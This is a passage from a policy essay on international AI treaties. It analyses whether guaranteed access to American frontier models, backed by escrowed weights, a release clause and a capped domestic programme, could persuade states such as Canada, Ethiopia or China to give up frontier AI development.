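A mistaken release is also permanent. Someone who steals the weights can strip out the safeguards and pass on copies, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. A vault holding every leading company's models would attract the world's best intelligence services. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that security good enough to stop them could take many years to develop.

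The escrow holder must also be able to resist the supplier. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a different use of escrow, in which the United States would deposit money or other assets to show that it will keep its commitments. One difficulty is that an aggressive United States with powerful AI might take the assets back. It would not need to take back model weights, because the company would still have the original. It would only have to persuade the holder's government to delay their release.

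Splitting the deposit reduces both dangers. Canada would keep the encrypted weights on sealed hardware, and institutions in five other countries would each hold part of the key. Any three parts would be enough to unlock the weights. A thief would need the encrypted weights and three parts of the key, and the United States would have to win over three of the five countries to block a release. The sealed hardware would remain the weak point because Canada might break into it.

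> Within 30 days of releasing a Qualifying Model, the Provider shall place an encrypted copy, with the software needed to run it, on sealed hardware in the Recipient State. The Key Holders in Annex J shall release the key if the panel finds that supply has stopped in breach of this Agreement. If that model is suspended for a defect, they shall instead release the key to the most recent earlier model that is not.

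The model weights have to be deposited before a dispute begins, because the transfer is an export and a government about to cut off access would refuse to license it.

### Keeping the last model supplied

Canada could also ask for the right to keep running the last model it received, even if it never gets another. API access alone would leave Canada with no model to run once supply ends, so this right requires a local copy and a key that doesn't expire at that point.

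Keeping the model means that nothing has to change on the day access ends. A hospital that has already checked the model's summaries for errors can keep using it while testing a replacement over months instead of a weekend. The kept model would stay ahead of free ones for a few months at most.

The supplier will worry about an old model that it can no longer repair. Allowing its use for two years, and only for essential services, would give Canada time to switch to a replacement and would retire the model before its safeguards were badly out of date.

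### A capped national programme

These measures keep the hospital running, but keeping engineers in Canada would require the treaty to let the country go on training its own models below the limit.

Britain is getting a national model without trying to match the leaders. A group of British firms is training the open-weight model on the public supercomputer Isambard-AI, with release planned for late 2026. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski think that frontier training is out of reach for states that start with little, but that these states can afford to adapt open models for a few million dollars each and to employ people who can test and run them.

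A limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow much more than that. If the leaders train with ten times that amount, Canada could match their current models about 27 months from now, provided it keeps up with their methods. The result would be a poor substitute for the newest model, but Canada would have a team that had recently trained a large model and would take years to replace.

Suppliers may object that the same team could move quickly to a forbidden model. The fuel bank's designers accepted a comparable risk. The IAEA states that the bank does not affect its members' right to develop their own fuel-cycle facilities, which can include enrichment plants capable of producing material for bombs. Several recipients could run one AI programme together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed after the cut-off that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Britain,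 Australia and Singapore. In a joint programme each state would pay less, and its partners would probably notice if it took the work further alone. The pool would also be large enough to train a frontier model if its members agreed to, so the United States might prefer five separate, smaller programmes.

### Release from restraint

As a last resort, Canada can ask to be released from its own promise. The strong suspension clause already allows this when the United States continues a security suspension without the panel's approval. The treaty should also allow it for any long and unjustified loss of supply, because general treaty law might not.

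Under the Vienna Convention rule that Finke quotes, a state can normally invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change. After June 2026, nobody negotiating an access clause could say that a cut-off was unforeseen. Several arms treaties let a state withdraw over "extraordinary events", but members may disagree about what qualifies, and many still reject North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. None of the treaties in Finke's survey sets specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. An access treaty should therefore name the failure of supply as a ground for release.

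Finke recommends a withdrawal clause mainly in case a state outside the agreement starts to catch up, and would leave it out if no such state existed. A recipient has a separate reason to want one, because it accepted restraint in exchange for access and the supplier could cut that access off. Finke also argues that a state with no acceptable way out is more likely to break the agreement. If Canada withdrew and trained its own models, doing so openly with inspectors present would be safer than doing so in secret.

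The value of the release depends on how fast Canada could use it. With Finke's construction times of four to 12 months and perhaps three more months for training, Canada would have a model after seven to 15 months if money, power, engineers and chips were ready. By contrast, Britain's June 2026 plan for a £750 million national supercomputer aims for 2030. The United States could also refuse to sell Canada the chips, and would be likely to if it had just cut off the models. The supplier knows that a state in that position gets very little from its release.

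A state that could restart AI development within a few months has a much stronger threat, but it also alarms everyone else. To Japan or France, a Canada released from the treaty would look like the outsider in Finke's scenario, which has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build. They might leave the treaty as well, and one unjustified cut-off could then lead several countries to abandon their restraint.

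To deal with the outsider, Finke proposes a four-month notice period, based on the shorter construction time, so that other states have time to respond. This works well here too. A state with no data centre loses nothing by waiting, because building one takes at least four months, but a state that already has the machines has to wait until the others have had that notice.

> If supply has stopped for 30 days in breach of this Agreement, the Recipient State may give notice of release. It may build and equip facilities as soon as it has given notice. From four months after the notice, it may also train systems above the limit in Annex A, under the same licences, tests and inspections as developers in the Supplier State. Its restraint resumes 12 months after supply resumes.

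Because of the condition on licences and inspections, Canada would join the states that develop frontier AI under supervision and would still be bound by the safety rules. The final 12 months stop the United States from restoring service the day before Canada's first training run and cutting it again a month later. Canada also needs the capped programme and its own reserve of chips to make the release a serious threat, because without them it would lack the necessary people and machines.

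Under a halt treaty this remedy would be reckless, because a released state could train above a limit meant to protect everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead requires a departing state to give up its large clusters. But escrow works best under a halt, because the deposited copy hardly goes out of date when nobody is training stronger models, and Canada could keep using it for years.

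## Judging whether the offer would induce a state to give up development

Deposited weights and a right of release would limit Canada's losses if the United States broke its promise, but Canada might still do better by never signing. Its government can already buy American models and could pay for an attempt to build its own. It should agree to give up development only if the treaty is better than either option.

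### The test and its five terms

Whether access is enough depends on one probability and four values, all measured on the same scale of benefit to the recipient:

- ***T***, the value of access under the treaty while the supplier honours it
- ***p***, the chance that the supplier honours it
- ***F***, the value of the fallback, mainly open-weight models, if it doesn't
- ***M***, the value of the access the state would have as a non-party
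- ***D***, the net value of the state's own frontier programme, meaning what it would add to *M* after its costs.

A state that signs can expect *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*. A state that stays out gets *M*, plus *D* if it builds. Access alone therefore induces restraint only if

*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *M* > *D*

The left side is the gain from access. Suppose *T* is 10, *F* is 6 and *p* is 0.9, all invented figures. Signing is then worth 9 + 0.6 = 9.6. If American companies sell to non-parties almost as freely as to parties, *M* might be 9, and the gain is only 0.6. If only parties can buy, a non-party has just the open-weight models, so *M* falls to 6 and the gain rises to 3.6.

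| Chance that the supplier honours the treaty | Value of signing | Gain if companies sell to everyone (*M* = 9) | Gain if only parties can buy (*M* = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 8.8 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

With open sales, even a state with no programme to give up should refuse if *p* is below 0.75. That is a demanding standard for a long treaty. If supply has a 10% chance of ending for good each year, Canada can expect about 5.9 years of access in ten, so *p* is about 0.59. Keeping *p* near 0.9 for a decade requires an annual risk of about 2%.

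Delay can also push the value of signing well below what the open market provides. If a long capability lag cut *T* from 10 to 8, signing would be worth only 7.8 at *p* = 0.9.

The supplier also has to consider *D*. If *D* is zero or less, the state wasn't going to build a frontier model anyway, so the offer secures no extra restraint. If *D* is larger than the gain, the state refuses. With open sales the gain is 0.6, so the offer changes the behaviour only of states whose *D* is between 0 and 0.6.

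### What the proponents propose

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, presents access as part of a trade that helps both sides. It uses the Marshall Plan as a precedent, in which American aid rebuilt Western Europe and gave the United States stronger allies and new markets. In one example, allies get monitored access to private frontier models in return for taking steps at home to stop weaponised AI from spreading.

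*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that member states commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits, and keeping non-members from obtaining high-risk systems. The shared benefits would compensate states for the burden of the other two commitments, and could include subsidised access, chips set aside to run models, and cash.

Both proposals require less of states than an access clause does. O'Keefe's members can go on developing frontier AI under safety rules. *Sharing the AI Windfall* does consider a state that gives up its advanced AI programme, but it suggests that the United States might then have to share power as well as benefits, which could mean giving that state some control over how Americans use their most advanced models. Both works therefore support trading access for safety regulation, but neither claims that access alone would persuade a capable state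 to stop development.

O'Keefe also warns against offering benefits that a state could keep after breaking its promise, such as chips and model weights. This is a fair objection to handing over weights when a state signs. It is weaker against a deposit of encrypted weights whose key holders release the key only after the supplier's breach, provided that the state cannot access the weights before then.

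### The objection that markets will do it anyway

Dennis and colleagues raise the possibility that benefit sharing is redundant. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times, and API prices for leading models had fallen. They add that most people will never need to develop a system from scratch to benefit from AI. In the test's terms, *M* may already be close to *T*.

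One reply is that a model on sale may still cost too much. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model, a million tokens in and a million out, cost $18 a month in early 2025. This was about 9% of monthly income per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. At the November 2026 price of Claude Fable 5.2, the same use costs $48 a month. The price of a given level of ability falls quickly, but an access clause promises the newest models. This reply is weak for Canada, which can afford to pay.

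Reliability matters more to Canada. If parties and non-parties get the same model, the treaty's advantage is that parties are less likely to lose access. Let *q* be the chance that a non-party keeps its access. Then *M* = *qT* + (1 − *q*)*F*, and the gain from access simplifies to (*p* − *q*)(*T* − *F*). The earlier figure of *M* = 9 corresponds to *q* = 0.75, so the gain is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, as before.

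Events in 2026 gave governments reason to lower *q*. After the June cut-off, the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). British testers lost and regained their early access even though British policy had not changed.

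If *q* fell to 0.5 and *p* stayed at 0.9, the gain would rise from 0.6 to 1.6. But the government that made ordinary access unreliable would be the same one promising to honour the treaty. If Canada therefore lowered *p* to 0.65 as well, the gain would return to 0.6. A cut-off makes the offer more attractive only if the treaty would have prevented it, so a domestic statute and sealed hardware add more to the offer's appeal than a better model does.

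Finke expects great powers to comply with a treaty limiting AI mainly to protect their reputations, because the material penalties for breaking it would be small. Reputation matters more if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, but Finke is unsure they will. *Sharing the AI Windfall* similarly warns that a country far enough ahead in AI might break its promises with almost no consequences, and that other governments that foresee this may refuse deals they would otherwise want. In that case, *p* would fall as the models improved, just when the recipient had become most dependent on them.

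### Exclusion as pressure

A supplier that can't raise *T* or *p* can still make its offer look better by lowering *M*. Belfield's chip agreement works this way, and O'Keefe's proposal would let members cut off frontier hardware and software to states that break the rules.

If non-parties have only open-weight models, *M* equals *F*, and the gain from access becomes *p*(*T* − *F*). The threat is therefore only as strong as the supplied models' advantage over free ones. ORF Middle East, a think tank, judges that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business work and cost far less than American proprietary models. If *F* rose from 6 to 9, the gain at *p* = 0.9 would fall from 3.6 to 0.9.

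*F* also varies by use. For research, it depends on how fast inventions reach the market. In June 2026, Leicht told the podcast host Reed that a few months' lead in finding a new material matters little if the product takes 24 months to leave the factory. But the leader could patent the discovery first, and as automation shortens production times, small leads could add up to a large one.

Dennis and colleagues describe how exclusion can become coercion when a powerful state introduces controls on a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offers to ease them in return for signing a treaty. Suppose a government's position was worth 9 when it could buy models on the open market. After the controls, its position is worth 6 outside the treaty. If it thinks the treaty has a 70% chance of holding, signing has an expected value of 8.8. It signs, but it is worse off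 than before the controls and has also lost the right to build its own models.

Supporters of exclusion can answer that a safety agreement fails if non-members ignore it, and that a supplier may choose its customers. This is a good argument for withholding advanced chips, which a state could use to train a dangerous model. It is a much weaker argument for withholding ordinary API access, because turning away a foreign hospital's queries doesn't prevent any training run. A treaty could reserve early releases, restricted models and guaranteed capacity for parties and leave ordinary sales unchanged, so no existing customer would lose anything. If that put *M* at 8, the gain would be 1.6 at *p* = 0.9.

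Complete exclusion can also create the programmes that the treaty is meant to prevent, because *D* depends on *M*. Suppose a Canadian frontier model would be worth 8 after its costs. While Canada can buy American models worth 9, it has no reason to build, and *D* is −1. Once American companies stop selling to Canada, the alternative is worth 6, and *D* rises to 2. Signing the treaty, worth 9.6, is still better than building, but only while Canada trusts the supplier. At *p* = 0.5, signing is worth 8, the same as building, and at any lower *p* Canada builds. A threat of exclusion could therefore lead Canada to build by making its government distrust the United States.

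### A state with no prospect of a frontier model

The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15%, the European Union 5%, and all other countries combined 5%. For Ethiopia, *D* is far below zero, so it gives up nothing today by promising not to build a frontier model and should sign for almost any net benefit.

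The supplier gets little from the state's promise not to develop frontier AI, at least at first, but might still want it. O'Keefe expects some states to loosen their AI laws to attract foreign money and talent, and a country with cheap electricity and no developers of its own could host a training run for a foreign company that wanted to escape the limits. The promise should therefore cover every model built on the state's territory, whoever owns it.

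Such a state may care more about other risks. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports on a workshop the program held with the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026. According to the memo, governments in many poorer economies worry more about AI displacing informal workers than about catastrophe. The memo also expresses doubt that the United States would bargain seriously with countries that have nothing it wants, and gives India's data and Brazil's energy as examples of what could interest it. An Ethiopian negotiator without such data or energy to offer might get a weak version of the clause, and would do better to ask for connections, training and subsidised use than for the newest model.

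### A middle power with money and talent

The term "middle power" covers many kinds of country. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) applies it to places that host no frontier developer but have enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy models. Whether a country could build a frontier model matters more when judging if the offer would induce it to give up development.

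Canada could pay to develop one leading model, but staying at the frontier would be harder. Leicht told Reed that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive frontier model, and about $100 billion more for every six months of delay. His rough guess is that the project would need 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. It would also rely on American coding agents at first, and the United States could withhold both the chips and the agents.

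Leicht doubts that any treasury would pay its share, since the project has no clear business case and the United States could retaliate with tariffs or by withdrawing intelligence cooperation. Governments like Canada's and Britain's are spending on domestic capability, but far below the scale of a lasting frontier programme. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* puts Britain's plan at £1.1 billion, less than 1% of Leicht's estimate.

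On these figures, *D* is probably negative for Canada acting alone, and even a modest access clause could pass the test. The United States would then be offering access mostly to guard against Canada changing its mind. Leicht considers an allied model the only real protection if Washington proves unreliable and frontier AI matters as much as some people expect. A second cut-off could make governments willing to pay for such a model.

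The clause could do more to prevent a joint project than a national one. If ten states split a $500 billion cost equally, each pays $50 billion. If five of them accept access instead, the other five must pay $100 billion each, and some will probably drop out. According to the Stanford memo, the United States might use bilateral deals this way to stop middle powers from organising an alternative to the American and Chinese systems. Canada's promise is therefore worth most to the United States while a joint project is still possible, so Canada should negotiate before its potential partners sign, or alongside them.

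Some middle powers have other ways to get access. Chatham House advises them to offer frontier companies specialised capabilities in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing infrastructure. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for advanced chips. A country that can trade something like that for access has a higher *M* and less reason to give up development in return for access.

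### A rival at or near the frontier

The offer would not come close to inducing China to give up development. OpenAI and Anthropic already exclude China, so threatening to withhold their models takes nothing away from it. China also produces the best open-weight models, which give it a foundation for its industry, armed forces and influence abroad.

Suppose that *D*, the value of what China would give up, is 8, that *M* is 6, and that China's government thinks an American promise has a 50% chance of lasting. The gain from access is then 2. If the government trusted the promise completely, the gain would still be only 4, half of *D*.

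*Sharing the AI Windfall* reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. China might fear that the United States would break the agreement, keep sole control of a powerful technology, and give China little in return for stopping. The essay therefore suggests that China could halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart after a breach. This makes signing less risky for China but also makes its restraint less valuable to the United States.

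Access could still be one part of a larger settlement. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share some benefits with competitors to reassure them about their basic economic and security interests. They expect this to be harder politically than sharing benefits with allies.

If China signed, the incentives for every other recipient would also change, because Chinese companies supply many of the models those states would fall back on. If these companies stopped training stronger models, *F* might fall from 6 to 4 over a few years. The gain from access over exclusion would then rise from 3.6 to 5.4, giving other states more reason to sign, but they would also lose more if the United States later cut them off. A recipient that relies on Chinese models as its fallback should ask for stronger guarantees before China joins.

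### Self-determination

Some states want to control AI as well as use it. Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its people's values and interests, without undue outside control. They list a ban on developing competing AI models among the conditions that could undermine it. Accepting such a ban is the central promise a state would make under an access clause.

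Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that governments in the Global Majority (most countries outside the rich West) want control over AI and sovereignty in its use. Some history supports their argument. Poorer countries have shared genetic resources for research under international agreements but have usually not received the resulting products, such as those for pandemics.

In the test, the value of control is part of *D*, and supplying a better model does not reduce it, so a government that cares enough about owning its technology will refuse access however good the model is.

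Most governments probably don't insist on complete independence in AI. The Stanford memo suggests that "AI sovereignty" usually means being able to make choices in the national interest, since few people think complete independence is feasible. It predicts that countries will combine assured access to foreign models with domestic capacity to fall back on if that access fails. An access clause can accommodate this if it lets the recipient train models below the limit, use rival suppliers and regulate the models it receives.

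A vote would meet more of the demand. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists "seats at the table" that the United States could offer, including a role in choosing the tests that frontier models must pass and a say in how the models are used. Washington would probably refuse to give Canada a veto over deployment, because that would be a large concession. A Canadian vote on what counts as a vetted model seems attainable, because Canada's safety institute can contribute to the work.

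### The value of others' restraint

Access is only part of what a treaty offers. A government that fears a disaster from uncontrolled AI may accept restraint so that others will accept it too. Call this value *R*. The condition then becomes

*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *M* + *R* > *D*

*R* includes only the restraint that depends on this state's signature. If the United States and China limit each other, Canada is safer whether or not it signs, so *R* may be close to zero for Canada even if the treaty matters a great deal to Canadians. Dennis and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because every state benefits from common standards but each may gain by ignoring them. A treaty can increase *R* by taking effect only once a list of capable states has ratified it. A refusal by any of those states would then keep the treaty from taking effect, though each could use that power to demand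 better terms.

For a rival, *R* can be much larger than the gain from access. In the earlier example, China gained 2 from access and would give up 8, so *R* would have to exceed 6. That is plausible if China's signature also stops the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats these two countries as the main actors any AI agreement needs, and it relies on each one's interest in stopping the other. That may be why its articles could omit access.

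*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a scenario in which an American system can automate almost all remote work and China threatens war if development continues. The resulting agreement mainly slows the United States, while China, which gives up less, might also get access to the previous generation of models. China would sign to slow American development, and access would be a small additional benefit.

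Under a licensed-development treaty, *R* could be negative for China, because its restraint would lengthen the lead of an American industry that was still advancing. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that a secure American lead could benefit everyone by giving developers time for safety work. China would have to believe that the Americans would use the time that way and that they wouldn't use the lead against it. Neither seems likely at present. An access clause in a licensed-development treaty is therefore better suited to allies than to rivals.

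*R* also depends on how dangerous a government thinks AI is. The Stanford memo reports that many middle powers and emerging economies regard large-scale cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents as remote. Although the stated reason for the June cut-off was a dangerous capability, the cut-off mostly increased their concern about an American "kill switch". The memo adds that their view could change if widely available models begin to cause serious harm across borders. Until then, a supplier that relies mainly on fear of AI will persuade few governments that don't already share that fear.

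### What governments have said they would accept

As of December 2026, no state has agreed to give up frontier AI development in exchange for access to another state's models. The United Arab Emirates came closest when it limited its cooperation with China to get American AI technology, but it did not promise to stop building models.

Public statements since the June cut-off suggest that allies would accept conditions on how they use American AI. The "trusted partners" exemption G7 leaders discussed would have required recipients to accept American terms on use and oversight, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. Rose and colleagues relied on diplomatic sources for their account of the talks, so how much any government would have accepted is uncertain.

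Canada's statements suggest that it would not readily give up AI development. When Prime Minister Carney launched a national AI strategy in early June, before the cut-off, he warned that AI could be "weaponised" against Canadians (AFP, *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance*, 2026). After the cut-off, he said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*, 2026). A treaty could fit that position if it let Canada train models below a limit and buy from several suppliers, but not if it required Canada to close its laboratories and rely on American companies.

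In Britain, politicians have called for domestic AI, and so has George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute. He says the country needs its own AI because a foreign supplier could cut it off, according to *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026).

Governments have joined American-led arrangements that require less of them than giving up development. Pax Silica, a US initiative on AI supply chains that covers minerals, chips, computing power and models, has 24 signatories, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. Japan and South Korea joined early, and the European Union followed in late June 2026 after initial opposition from France. All three joined despite growing doubts about whether the United States can be trusted. If cooperation on chips and minerals also brings reliable access to models, allies will have little reason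 to give up development in exchange for that access. The United States would then have to offer money, a share in decisions or restraint of its own.
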